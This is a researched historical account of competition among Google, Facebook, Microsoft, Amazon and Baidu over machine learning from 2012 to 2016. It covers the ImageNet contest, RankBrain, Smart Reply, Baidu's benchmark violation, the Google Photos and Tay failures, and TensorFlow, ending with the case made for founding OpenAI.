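# Competition among technology firms over machine learning around 2015, and the case for new AI research laboratories

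## What set off the competition over machine learning?

Between 2012 and 2015 Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese search company Baidu began to compete over machine learning, software that derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. All five are platform firms, meaning their online services reach hundreds of millions of users. They added machine learning to those services, hired from the same small group of researchers, and gave away tools that they hoped others would adopt. Some observers, including a few in the industry, concluded that the rivalry would leave very few organisations in control of a powerful technology, with too little time to make it safe. They wanted a research laboratory outside the large firms. The best-known result is OpenAI, which its founders announced as a non-profit on 11 December 2015.

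### Machine learning, deep learning and training

Artificial intelligence is the broadest term, and it includes programs that only follow rules of logic. Machine learning is a part of artificial intelligence, and deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes a number on.

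Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto researcher who kept working on neural networks through decades when few others did, explained their layers to the journalist Roger Parloff using the example of a bird (*Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life*, 2016). The first layer finds small edges in the pixels, dark on one side and bright on the other. The next layer responds to corners where two edges meet, which might be the tip of a beak. A higher layer responds to edges arranged in a circle, which might be a head, and the one above that responds to beaks near heads.

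The network develops its beak detector through training, without a programmer writing it. It starts with random weights. The software runs an image that a person has already labelled through the layers and compares the answer with the label. It then works backwards through the network to calculate whether slightly increasing each weight would have made the error bigger or smaller. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more images. Researchers call the backward step backpropagation, and they had it by the mid-1980s.

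Early neural networks lacked training examples and computing power. They had one commercial success in the 1990s, a device that banks used to read handwritten digits on cheques, but other methods mostly worked better on the computers of the time, and researchers turned to those. Parloff estimates that computing power later increased by three to four orders of magnitude. In the late 2000s, researchers also discovered that graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia designed for video games, were 20 to 50 times more efficient than ordinary processors for neural networks. GPUs do many small calculations at once, which is almost all that training involves.

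Data was the other constraint. Nearly every commercial use of deep learning in this period needed labelled data, but almost none of the many pictures on the internet had reliable labels. The platform firms had an advantage that a university could not easily copy. Their users constantly supplied search queries, photographs and speech, and often something close to a label as well, since a click on a search result is a rough judgement that the result was good.

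The same method also served very different products. Andrew Ng, who led deep-learning work first at Google and then at Baidu, described it to Parloff as a mapping from A to B, such as from an audio clip to a transcript, from an email to whether it is spam, or from a loan application to the likelihood of repayment. This is a large part of why a search company, a social network and an online shop all wanted to hire the same few people.

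### The ImageNet contest of October 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li began to assemble in 2007. From 2010 she and her colleagues ran a yearly contest on part of it. Every team trained its software on the same set of about 1.2 million images, then used it to sort unseen pictures into 1,000 categories. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right category is not among the program's five best guesses.

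The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), lists the results up to 2014. The 2015 figure comes from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America, with the University of Illinois and Rutgers | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
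| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, a start-up | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% |

No team entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and only one did in 2012. That entry came from Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The runner-up, a group at the University of Tokyo, scored 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had changed some categories since then, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the older methods had largely stopped improving.

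The Toronto team had an error rate of 16.4% with the contest's own images and 15.3% with a version that also drew on the rest of ImageNet, and writers quote both figures. Parloff overstates the result in describing it as almost twice as accurate as the nearest competitor. The share of pictures sorted correctly rose from about 74% to about 85%, which cut errors by roughly 40%, far more than anyone had managed in a single year.

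*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. The software adjusted the weights after every 128 images and went through the training set of 1.2 million images about 90 times, making some 840,000 adjustments in all. This took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards made for gamers. The training set was too small for a network of that size, which tended to memorise the images, so the team added cropped and mirrored copies.

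The equipment was cheap and the images were free, so a professor and two students could beat everyone in 2012. The scarce resource was knowledge of how to make a deep network train properly. But Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster GPUs and bigger datasets. If that was right, the advantage would pass to whoever could buy the most chips and gather the most data. The table is consistent with this, but two corporate wins are weak evidence, and NEC and Xerox had already won with older methods.

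Other researchers changed their minds quickly. The Toronto group recalled in a later prologue to their paper that the leading computer vision conference had once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, the French researcher who pioneered this type of network. It did so on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in its first three years combined, and the vast majority used deep networks. By 2015 the winning error rate was below the roughly 5% of a trained person on the same task. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017, when the error rate had reached 2.25%.

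Some firms were already using deep learning before October 2012. Microsoft had invited Hinton to visit in the summer of 2009, and its first prototypes for speech recognition improved accuracy by more than 30%, according to Peter Lee, later a head of Microsoft Research. Microsoft put deep learning into commercial speech products in 2011, and Google did so in August 2012. Google's deep learning research group, Google Brain, drew wide press attention in June 2012 with a network that used 1,000 computers and picked out cats in unlabeled YouTube images.

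So Microsoft and Google already knew about deep learning before the ImageNet result. ImageNet gave everyone the same public measurement, on data that no firm controlled, in a task where the older methods had every chance to win. The result was harder for an executive to discount than a promising internal prototype or a rival's press release, and it showed that deep learning's gains were not limited to speech.

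### What the firms did next

Baidu made the first offer, $12 million to Hinton. On a Toronto lawyer's advice, he instead formed a company with his two students and auctioned it by email from a hotel room on Lake Tahoe. Metz, a technology journalist whose book *Genius Makers* tells the story, names four bidders: Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up in London. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he preferred to work at Google, according to the Wharton business school's summary of Metz's account. The University of Toronto's public announcement, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company* (2013), gave no price, so the $44 million figure comes from Metz's reporting.

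The company had three people and no product. An auction for it is the earliest clear sign that the firms were watching one another as well as the technology. The main steps up to the founding of OpenAI were these:

- **2011:** Google starts Google Brain. Ng is among its founders.
- **March 2013:** Google buys the Toronto company. Krizhevsky and Sutskever move to Google, and Hinton divides his time between Google and the university.
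- **December 2013:** Facebook opens an artificial intelligence laboratory, Facebook AI Research, under LeCun.
- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010.
- **2014:** Baidu hires Ng as its chief scientist.
- **June 2015:** Facebook adds a laboratory in Paris.

The same names recur because there were so few experts in the field. LeCun had worked under Hinton after finishing his doctorate, Ng went from Google to Baidu, and Sutskever would leave Google to help found OpenAI. DeepMind bid in one auction and was for sale about a year later. According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) draws on, Hassabis sold DeepMind partly because he understood that whoever could keep funding the contest would win it. That account has the benefit of twelve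 years of hindsight, but any laboratory that wanted to stay independent would face the same problem.

Each firm had its own reasons to care about machine learning. Google earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and The Next Web's *Google acquires Canadian neural networks startup DNNresearch* (2013) reported that Google bought the Toronto company to improve image and voice search. Voice assistants from other firms also threatened Google's advertising income, because a person who asks Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa a question aloud may never see a page of Google results or the advertisements on it. Baidu was in much the same position in China.

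Facebook also sold advertising, but in a feed of posts, and its income depended on predicting which posts and advertisements each user would respond to. More and more of those posts were photographs, which software had until then been unable to interpret. Microsoft had a search engine and a voice assistant, Cortana, and it also sold software and cloud services to other businesses, which would want speech recognition and translation built in. Amazon could use deep learning to improve Alexa and its shop. It was also in the safest position, because it rented out GPU time through its cloud business and so stood to earn something from deep learning whichever company was best at it.

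A firm that fell behind in machine learning could lose its position as the place where people start when they search, shop or talk to a phone. Such positions are very profitable and hard to win back, so a firm had reason to overspend on machine learning to protect its own, even though none of these businesses would have collapsed in 2013 without a good image classifier.

### Two meanings of "arms race"

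Writers soon called this an arms race. Penguin Random House's description of Metz's book *Genius Makers* refers to "a new kind of arms race" and includes OpenAI as a competitor alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

The phrase "AI arms race" already had a military meaning. In July 2015 a large group of AI researchers, joined by public figures such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without meaningful human control. They feared that states would compete to build them. The letter made the military meaning far more prominent during the same months when Musk and others were discussing a new laboratory, and readers of documents about either weapons or competition between firms can easily confuse the two worries.

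The two situations differ in ways that affect the remedy. States build weapons mainly because other states have them, and most would be better off if none did. A better translation service is useful even without rivals, and customers gain when firms compete to provide it. Firms also answer to courts and regulators, whereas states that want to restrain one another must negotiate treaties.

"Corporate AI race" should therefore be defined more narrowly, as rivalry in which firms speed up AI work because they expect to lose if others get there first. Heavy spending by several firms at once does not establish such rivalry, because they may all have noticed at about the same time that a method had started to work. University groups entering ImageNet switched to deep learning just as fast as anyone, even though they had no market to defend. The auction is better evidence of rivalry, because the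 bidders were paying partly to keep three people from joining their competitors.

### The argument for a new laboratory

The argument that led to OpenAI consists of four claims, which people often state one after another without considering each separately.

1. **The firms were in a race.** This requires evidence that they moved faster, or released things earlier, because of one another.
2. **The race made AI less safe or concentrated power.** These are different harms, and a remedy for one can aggravate the other. A single dominant firm would have plenty of time for safety and far too much power, while ten evenly matched firms would have the opposite problem.
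3. **A new laboratory outside the platform firms would help.** It might give researchers somewhere else to go and set a better example. It would also be one more competitor for the same people and chips.
4. **Openness would help.** If the laboratory published its work, no firm could keep the technology to itself. Every firm could also use that work to go faster.

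## How quickly did the firms put machine learning into their services, and what went wrong?

In October 2015 Google disclosed that a machine-learning system had for some months been helping to rank results in its search engine, which brought in most of its income. Ten days later it released software that drafted replies to email. Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon brought out translators and assistants in the same period. How the firms built and tested these products, and what they did when one failed, is better evidence of whether they were racing each other than the number of launches or their speed, which does not establish a race by itself.

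### RankBrain

Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist at Google, described the search system, RankBrain, to Jack Clark of Bloomberg for a story published on 26 October 2015. *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (Clark, 2015) reports that the team began with about five engineers and spent a year on the system. The head of search then approved it for all of Google search in early 2015, and the effort grew to dozens of people. The technology journalist Steven Levy, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, dated the launch to April 2015.

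The system's main job was to handle searches that nobody had typed before, which made up about 15% of each day's total. The *FAQ* from Search Engine Land, a trade publication about search engines, puts that total at three billion, which makes about 450 million new searches a day. Google could already match "shoe" to "shoes" and "sneakers" to "running shoes", but it relied largely on lists and databases that people had compiled, and people could not compile lists for searches that had not been made yet.

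RankBrain first turns words and phrases into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software sets these numbers by processing a huge amount of text and adjusting the lists until words that occur in similar surroundings have similar numbers. Google referred Search Engine Land to its earlier work on word vectors, in which software had learned the concept of a capital city from news articles alone. In such a system, the numerical step from "France" to "Paris" is roughly the same as the step from "Italy" to "Rome".

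When an unfamiliar query arrives, RankBrain can therefore look for familiar ones with similar vectors. Google's example was "What's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain?" A program that matches words might look for shoppers, but one that compares vectors can place the question close to "top level of the food chain", a shorter and much more common search for which Google has a better idea of what people want. Search Engine Land paired the two searches as its own illustration, since Google did not publish the details.

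Reports differed on how many searches RankBrain handled. Clark wrote that it had interpreted a "very large fraction" of all queries. Search Engine Land's *Meet RankBrain* at first gave the share as 15%, then withdrew the figure in a postscript. The same publication's FAQ took Google to mean a large fraction of the 15% of queries that were new, and The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* also applied the phrase only to new queries. Clark's post on Twitter, which the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp reproduced, supports the wider reading. He wrote that Google used RankBrain on a very large fraction of queries and that it was particularly good with the 15% Google had not seen before.

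The disagreement soon stopped mattering, because in June 2016 Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, told Levy that RankBrain was "involved in every query". Search Engine Land's *Google uses RankBrain for every search, impacts rankings of “lots” of them* reported his comments, including that RankBrain changed the order of results for many queries. Separately, Clark's figure of "millions of queries a second" looks plainly wrong, because three billion a day is about 35,000 a second.

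Corrado also said that RankBrain had become the third most important signal in search within months. Google's software weighs hundreds of signals when it orders results, such as the words on a page or the links to it. In March 2016 Google named the top two as content and links, without saying which came first. Google did not explain how it measured importance, so the ranking shows little more than that it valued the system highly.

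The best-known figures come from a test in which Google asked engineers who worked on its search software to look at some pages and guess which one its search technology would rank on top. They were right 70% of the time, and RankBrain was right 80% of the time. This doesn't prove that RankBrain found better pages than people could, because the task was to predict what Google's search engine would do. A program could score 100% by copying the existing order, without improving any searches. Clark's report also omits the number of pages and engineers. Corrado's other claim is more relevant because it concerns users. He said that in Google's experiments, switching RankBrain off did as much damage as forgetting to serve half the pages on Wikipedia, though this is a company's description of its own unpublished data.

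Google had the computing power to train such a system quickly. The tutorial slides *Large Scale Distributed Systems for Training Neural Networks* (Dean and Vinyals, 2015) list RankBrain as training on 500 replicas, which are copies of the model that each work on different examples. Each replica calculates a small change to the shared weights and sends it to a central store, which adds the change to the weights and sends back the new values. For one image network on the slides, going from 10 replicas to 50 cut the training time from 80.3 hours to 19.6. A group with enough machines for 50 replicas could therefore get the result of an experiment by the next day instead of waiting more than three days.

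Little in this history suggests that Google rushed. RankBrain did all its learning offline, from batches of past searches, and Google tested each new version before it went live. Microsoft had been using a machine-learning system called RankNet since 2005 in what became its Bing search engine, so Google was not reacting to a surprise from a rival. Bing also gave good results when Search Engine Land asked it the food-chain question. Google's obvious commercial interest in protecting its lead in search seems to have made it careful in this case.

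### Email replies, translation and assistants

Google's Smart Reply went from research to product unusually fast. In 2014 three Google researchers, including Ilya Sutskever, proposed sequence-to-sequence learning, in which one neural network takes in a string of words and another produces one. About a year later, Google was using the method in Smart Reply, which offered users of its Inbox email app three short replies to a message. Time (2015) reported that the feature would launch on 5 November 2015.

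Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains the two networks. The first takes in the email one word at a time and condenses it into a vector, so that "Are you free tomorrow?" and "Does tomorrow work for you?" end up with similar numbers. The second starts from that vector and predicts a reply word by word. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the email and the preceding words.

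The first prototype tended to answer almost anything with "I love you". This followed from its training, since "I love you" is a very common reply and therefore a safe guess. The researchers corrected the fault by adjusting each reply's probability for how common that reply is in general. Suppose "I love you" has a 4% chance of following an email about a meeting and a 4% chance of following any email at all. The ratio is 1, so the email makes the reply no more likely than usual. If "Tuesday works" has a 2% chance here and a 0.1% chance in general, its ratio is 20, and the system ranks it higher. *Computer, respond to this email*, Google's announcement for users, credits feedback from the company's own staff, who tested the feature first and kept seeing the phrase at work.

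Even then, Google's engineers did not trust the network to write freely. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) point out in *Smart Reply* that the most likely reply may still be ungrammatical, too familiar ("thanks hon!") or offensive, and that banning particular words would not catch every offensive remark. They therefore drew up a set of acceptable replies in advance, starting from the most frequent sentences in anonymised email, and let the network choose only from that set. They used a separate, smaller network to decide whether to suggest replies at all. Another step ensured that the three suggestions differed in meaning, because the prototype had tended to offer three wordings of the same proposal to meet tomorrow.

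By 2016 Smart Reply was assisting with 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on mobile phones. Inbox was a separate app from Gmail, so this figure does not cover all of Google's email. Even so, the system processed hundreds of millions of messages a day, using a technique that had been a research proposal two years earlier.

Microsoft's Skype Translator did a harder job, translating a caller's speech into another language during the conversation. It linked a network that transcribed the speech, software that removed the "ums" and repetitions, a translation system and a synthetic voice, so an early mistake could spoil every later step. Clark (2015), in *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence*, counts it among that year's advances, although Microsoft had demonstrated it in May 2014 and opened a limited preview that December. Microsoft released it more widely in 2015.

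In August 2015, Facebook began testing an assistant called M with a small group of Messenger users in California. M relied heavily on human employees. When a user asked it to book a table or send flowers, for example, software proposed a response, which an employee checked or replaced. Facebook hoped the software would learn from the employees and take over more of their work. The company never released M widely and closed the service in January 2018.

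Of the assistants, Amazon's Alexa had the clearest effect on a rival. Amazon put it in a speaker, the Echo, which it sold by invitation from November 2014 and to everyone in the United States from June 2015. The device listened for its name, sent the words that followed to Amazon's servers and spoke the answer. In May 2016 Google announced its own speaker, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited Amazon on stage for the excitement about such devices. Google did follow Amazon into this market, but a gap of about eighteen months does not suggest panic, and firms in every industry copy successful products.

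### Counting Google's projects

Figures for how far deep learning had spread inside Google vary widely. A Google spokesperson told Parloff in 2016 that the company had two deep-learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 by September 2016. But in December 2015 Clark had written that Google went from "sporadic usage" in 2012 to "thousands of projects" in 2015, a figure later writers often quote as more than 2,700. Taken literally, the two accounts would mean that Google abandoned more than half of its projects within nine months while it was expanding the work.

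Clark and the spokesperson were probably counting different things. In the same week as Clark's article, Dean and Vinyals showed a chart of deep learning's growth at Google, at a conference that the article previews. The chart shows the number of code directories that contain a file describing a model. One product might have several such directories, and an experiment dropped after a week would have one too. If Clark's number came from the same data, which seems likely because he interviewed Dean for the article, it measures how often Google's engineers tried deep learning. The spokesperson may have meant projects in a narrower sense.

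Rao (2015), in *Meet Google's artificial intelligence chief*, reported that more than 100 teams were working with Google's machine-learning group in October 2015, up from a handful a year earlier. Vanian (2016), in *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future*, cited Parloff's article for the claim that the Google Brain team had created over 1,000 projects, but Parloff had attributed them to Google as a whole. None of these figures measures how many finished products used deep learning, or how much difference it made to them.

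Rao's article also reports computing use, which is harder to inflate. In 2015 machine-learning code used more computing power than anything else on Google's systems, which suggests that the company needed it for more than experiments. Google had also begun to run some of this code on chips of its own design, which it kept secret until 2016.

Machine learning also spread among firms with no search engine or social network to defend. Nvidia's chief executive, Jen-Hsun Huang, told Murray (2016), in *AI Goes Mainstream*, that his company had been talking to about 100 companies interested in deep learning two years earlier and was now working with more than 3,500, in finance, medical imaging and other industries. Huang was selling the chips, so he had reason to pick flattering numbers. But banks and makers of medical scanners do not adopt a technique out of fear of each other. Much of the rush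 would have happened without the rivalry between Google and Facebook, because the technique had become useful and cheap enough to try.

### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

The organisers of the ImageNet contest kept the correct labels of the test pictures secret. Teams could upload their software's answers to a scoring server only twice a week. This limit protected the test because a team that submits many slightly different versions and keeps the best gets a score that is partly luck. If the team also uses each score to decide what to change next, it gradually fits its software to those particular pictures.

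Baidu had built a supercomputer, Minwa, to do well at this kind of task. It had 144 GPUs, compared with the two the Toronto team had used in 2012. *Deep Learning Algorithms with Applications to Video Analytics for A Smart City* (2015) reports an early result from Minwa, a top-5 error of 5.98%. By May 2015, *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) reported 4.58% and called it the best result to date. Its results table lists this figure directly below Microsoft's 4.94% and Google's 4.82%, both from February that year.

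On 2 June 2015 the organisers announced that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. Two a week would have come to about 48. The organisers said results obtained this way were not comparable with anyone else's.

By a rough calculation, the extra submissions could account for a good part of Baidu's lead over Google, on which its claim to a record rested. The lead was 0.24 percentage points, or 240 of the 100,000 pictures in the test set. With an error rate near 4.7%, chance alone moves a score by about 0.07 points either way, so the best of 200 unrelated entries of equal quality would score almost 0.2 points better than its quality warranted. Baidu's entries were surely similar to one another, which reduces the effect, but learning from each score could increase it again. The extra submissions cannot account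 for the whole improvement from 5.98%.

The organisers asked Baidu to stay away from the server and the contest for 12 months, so it missed the 2015 contest, which Microsoft won. Baidu apologised, said that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed him.

Competition is a more plausible cause here than in either of the later failures. Three companies had claimed the lowest error on the same test within about four months, and the only purpose of Baidu's extra submissions was to improve its score. But the evidence is circumstantial. Baidu blamed one manager's decision and did not mention pressure to beat Google, and university researchers have also been known to tune their systems to a test. The extra submissions damaged a test that researchers shared, but they left no user of a Baidu service worse off. By December Google had reached an error of about 3.5%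 by averaging four copies of a network with 25 million weights. One of the six networks that Baidu averaged had 212.7 million, so size had proved less of an advantage than Baidu's paper implied.

### Google Photos

Google released its Photos app on 28 May 2015. The app sorted a user's pictures by what was in them, without the user having to label them. A month later Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that it had filed pictures of him and a friend, who is also Black, under "Gorillas". He posted the result on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer at Google, replied within hours, and the company apologised.

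ImageNet's top-5 error, the usual measure for image software, gives little warning of such a failure because it counts every mistake equally, whether the program confuses two breeds of terrier or labels a person as an ape. A network could beat a trained human on that measure and still make an error that no company would knowingly accept. Training data probably contributed as well. The New York Times reported in 2023 that two former Google employees blamed a collection of training images with too few photographs of Black people.

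Google first removed the label. Zunger said that it was also working on longer-term improvements, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. But in January 2018 Wired reported that it had tested the app with thousands of animal pictures, and searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" still found nothing. The New York Times found much the same in 2023. Google had prevented the app from repeating the insult by making it unable to find gorillas. That is defensible in a photo album, where users lose little without the feature, but it does not show that Google had repaired the classifier, and the same fix would be useless in a product that had to recognise gorillas.

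Nothing in the public accounts shows that a rival's plans were the reason Google didn't test its photo service for longer before launch. Google was certainly competing for users, as Parloff lists Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Baidu as all having photo search of this kind by 2016. It also had a warning in the weeks before the launch, when people complained that Flickr, Yahoo's photo service, had tagged a picture of a Black man "ape". Google went ahead on the opening day of its annual developer conference, a date it had fixed long before. A longer test with a wider range of people would very likely have found the fault, but a company with no competitors could have overlooked the same gap in its data.

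### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users soon found that it would repeat whatever they told it to and that it picked up material from its conversations. Some of them coordinated to feed it racist and sexist remarks. Tay was soon posting praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and tens of thousands of posts.

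Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised two days later. He wrote that the company had tested Tay with various groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had made a critical oversight about this one. He attributed the company's confidence to XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it already ran in China, which some 40 million people used without comparable trouble. The team had taken a design that worked in one setting and used it in another, where strangers could attack it in front of an audience.

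Lee's account does not mention rivals, but the timing gives some reason to suspect that competition played a part. A week after Tay's launch, Microsoft presented chatbots as a major part of its strategy at its developer conference, and Facebook opened Messenger to chatbots two weeks later. Each company wanted developers to build on its system first. Theories of races predict that firms in this situation will cut corners, but that prediction is not evidence that Microsoft did, and misplaced trust in its experience in China explains the failure well enough. Tay came three months after the announcement of OpenAI, so it cannot have been a reason for founding the laboratory, although Elon Musk soon cited it as a warning.

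Microsoft was less careful with Tay than Google had been with Smart Reply. Months earlier, Google's engineers had limited Smart Reply, a network trained on real messages, to replies they had approved, and had tested it on their colleagues first. An open-ended chatbot could not have worked from such a short list, but Microsoft could have prevented strangers from dictating what Tay said. Its next English-language chatbot, Zo, which appeared in December 2016, declined to discuss politics and other sensitive subjects.

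## Why did rivals give away software and hardware designs?

On 9 November 2015, four days after launching Smart Reply, Google published TensorFlow, the software its engineers used to build such features. Anyone could download it free, including engineers at Facebook and Microsoft. On 10 December Facebook promised to publish the plans for the servers on which it trained its neural networks, and OpenAI's founders announced their laboratory the next day. Google and Facebook had commercial reasons to give away these particular things, and over the same months Google kept a chip of its own design secret. The giveaways are therefore weaker evidence against a race than they seem, even though a firm that expects to lose unless it is first would normally keep its best tools to itself.

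### What Google released and what it kept

TensorFlow is a framework, a software library for building and training neural networks. Forty Google researchers explain how it works in *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), the white paper that came with the release. They include Sutskever, who was about to leave for OpenAI, and Yangqing Jia, who had written Caffe, an earlier free framework, as a student at Berkeley.

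A programmer describes a calculation to TensorFlow as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as multiplying two arrays of numbers, and the results pass along the lines between the nodes. TensorFlow is named after these arrays, which mathematicians call tensors. The framework orders the operations and divides them among the available processors, so the same description can run on a phone or on a machine with many GPUs.

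The framework also does the calculus that backpropagation requires. It traces the path from the error back to each weight, works out the effect of each operation along the way, and multiplies these effects together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. For an input of 3 it outputs 6, but the correct output is 5, and the error is the square of the difference, which is 1. Here a small change in the output changes the error twice as much, and a small change in the weight changes the output three times as much, so a small change in the weight changes the error six times as much. Training therefore lowers the weight a little. A version of Inception, the image network with which Google won the ImageNet contest in 2014, had 13.6 million weights and 36,000 operations in TensorFlow, which made doing these calculations by hand impractical.

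Google published three figures for TensorFlow's speed, all comparing it with the company's own older software. Dean and Monga (2015), in *TensorFlow*, a post for researchers, said the new system was twice as fast on some tests as DistBelief, which Google had used since 2011. Google's *TensorFlow*, the announcement for the public, reported a gain of up to five times, and the white paper reported a sixfold gain for Inception. Soumith Chintala, a Facebook researcher who helped run the rival framework Torch, published tests that month in which TensorFlow was slower than Torch on the same Nvidia card.

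Google chose the Apache 2.0 licence for TensorFlow, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying Google or publishing their changes. The licence also lets users rely on any of the contributors' patents that the code uses, but they lose that right if they sue anyone claiming that the software infringes a patent. A company could therefore build a product on TensorFlow with little legal risk. Google kept control of the name and of what went into the official version.

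Google also held back part of the software. The white paper describes one version of TensorFlow for a single machine and another that spreads the work over hundreds, but Google released only the first. Willis (2015) confirmed this a month later in *TensorFlow*, a review for the Linux news site LWN.net. He quoted Matt Mayo, a student of machine learning, who thought TensorFlow was little different from free libraries such as Theano if it couldn't use many machines. One machine could hold several GPUs, but using them required Nvidia's proprietary CUDA software. Google also left out EEG, an internal tool that shows, to the microsecond, where a training run is losing time.

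Google probably left out the version for many machines more for engineering reasons than for strategic ones. That version depended on Google's internal system for assigning jobs to machines, which Dean gave as the reason in a public discussion of the code that month. DistBelief had been almost impossible to share for the same reason. Google released a version for many machines on 13 April 2016, five months after the first release, and it would probably have waited longer if it had wanted to hobble its competitors.

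### Facebook's server

Facebook designed its server, Big Sur, around the Tesla M40, a GPU that Nvidia had released a month earlier. The server had room for eight GPUs of up to 300 watts each. Facebook said it was twice as fast as its previous machines, which it had built from standard parts, and expected to double the speed again by training one network across all eight GPUs. Much of the design was meant to make maintenance easier. A technician could remove the main circuit board within a minute, which had taken more than an hour on the older machines.

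Higginbotham (2015) reports in *Facebook Wants Everyone to Have Faster AI* that the design took 18 months. LeCun told her that one significant problem was negotiating with Facebook's data centre operators for enough electricity. Eight GPUs at 300 watts each draw 2.4 kilowatts, while an ordinary American wall circuit supplies at most 1.8. The finished server was about 30% cheaper than existing hardware built specially for AI.

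Facebook intended to submit the Big Sur plans to the Open Compute Project, which it had founded in 2011 so that companies could share designs for servers and other data-centre equipment. It had only promised to open-source Big Sur, though several headlines that day reported that it had already done so. In the same announcement, Facebook said its AI laboratory was more than tripling its investment in GPUs, but did not give a sum.

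### The chip Google kept secret

Google treated its own hardware differently. In May 2016 it disclosed that for more than a year it had been running neural networks in its data centres on a chip it had designed, the tensor processing unit. RankBrain was one of the systems that used it.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains why Google built its own chip. In 2013 the company estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognise speech would double the computing its data centres had to do. Buying ordinary processors to handle this would have been very expensive. Google's engineers designed the chip, had it manufactured and installed it within 15 months.

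Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying and adding, so the engineers gave the chip 65,536 small multipliers that work at the same time. The multipliers handle 8-bit whole numbers, which can take only 256 values. That is precise enough to run a network whose weights no longer change but too coarse for most training, so Google kept training its networks on other processors. On Google's own workloads the chip was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and GPUs of its generation.

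Google neither published the design nor sold the chip. In 2018 it began renting out a later version, which could also train networks. Treating the chip differently from Big Sur makes commercial sense, because a rival could have used it to answer many more spoken questions for the same money. The plans for Big Sur offered only a modest saving, since it was a better server for chips that Nvidia sold to everyone.

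### Releases by the other firms

The other large firms also gave away machine-learning software in these months.

| Date | Firm | Release |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Facebook | Modules that speed up Torch on GPUs |
| November 2015 | Google | TensorFlow |
| November 2015 | Microsoft | Distributed Machine Learning Toolkit, for training on many machines |
| November 2015 | IBM | SystemML, for machine learning on large business databases |
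| January 2016 | Baidu | Warp-CTC, which speeds up training for speech recognition |
| January 2016 | Microsoft | CNTK, a framework from its speech researchers |
| May 2016 | Amazon | DSSTNE, the framework behind its product recommendations |
| September 2016 | Baidu | PaddlePaddle, its general framework |

In a July 2016 report, published in the Macau Daily Times as *Google sprints ahead in AI building blocks, leaving rivals wary* (2016), Clark wrote that Google's competitors had "rushed" to give away similar software after Google released TensorFlow. The dates only partly support this. IBM had promised to give away SystemML in June 2015, before anyone outside Google had seen TensorFlow, and Microsoft's toolkit came out within days of TensorFlow, too soon to have been written in response.

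CNTK is a better example. Microsoft had offered it since April 2015, but only for academic use. Eleven weeks after TensorFlow appeared, Microsoft moved it to the code-sharing site GitHub, on terms that let businesses use it too. Abadi and colleagues had listed CNTK among the tools that ran on one machine, but in April 2016 VentureBeat's *Google launches TensorFlow 0.8 with support for distributed model training* listed it among those that could already train models across several. Microsoft was therefore giving away software for distributed training a few months before Google did.

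Journalists were also quick to see rivalry in coincidental release dates. In February 2016, Facebook published a collection of children's stories for training language software, and the technology site SiliconANGLE presented it as an answer to a Google release a few days earlier. But Facebook's researchers had already described the collection in a paper the previous November.

### What the firms got in return

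Hiring was one reason to publish, because researchers were scarce. People who learned TensorFlow at university could start work at Google without retraining, and Google could offer jobs to the outsiders who contributed the best code. Wired Campus' *What Google's New Open-Source Software Means for Artificial-Intelligence Research* (2015) quoted Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, calling TensorFlow's release "part of a platform ploy" to attract developers and new employees. This motive is plausible, though Google published no count of the people it hired this way.

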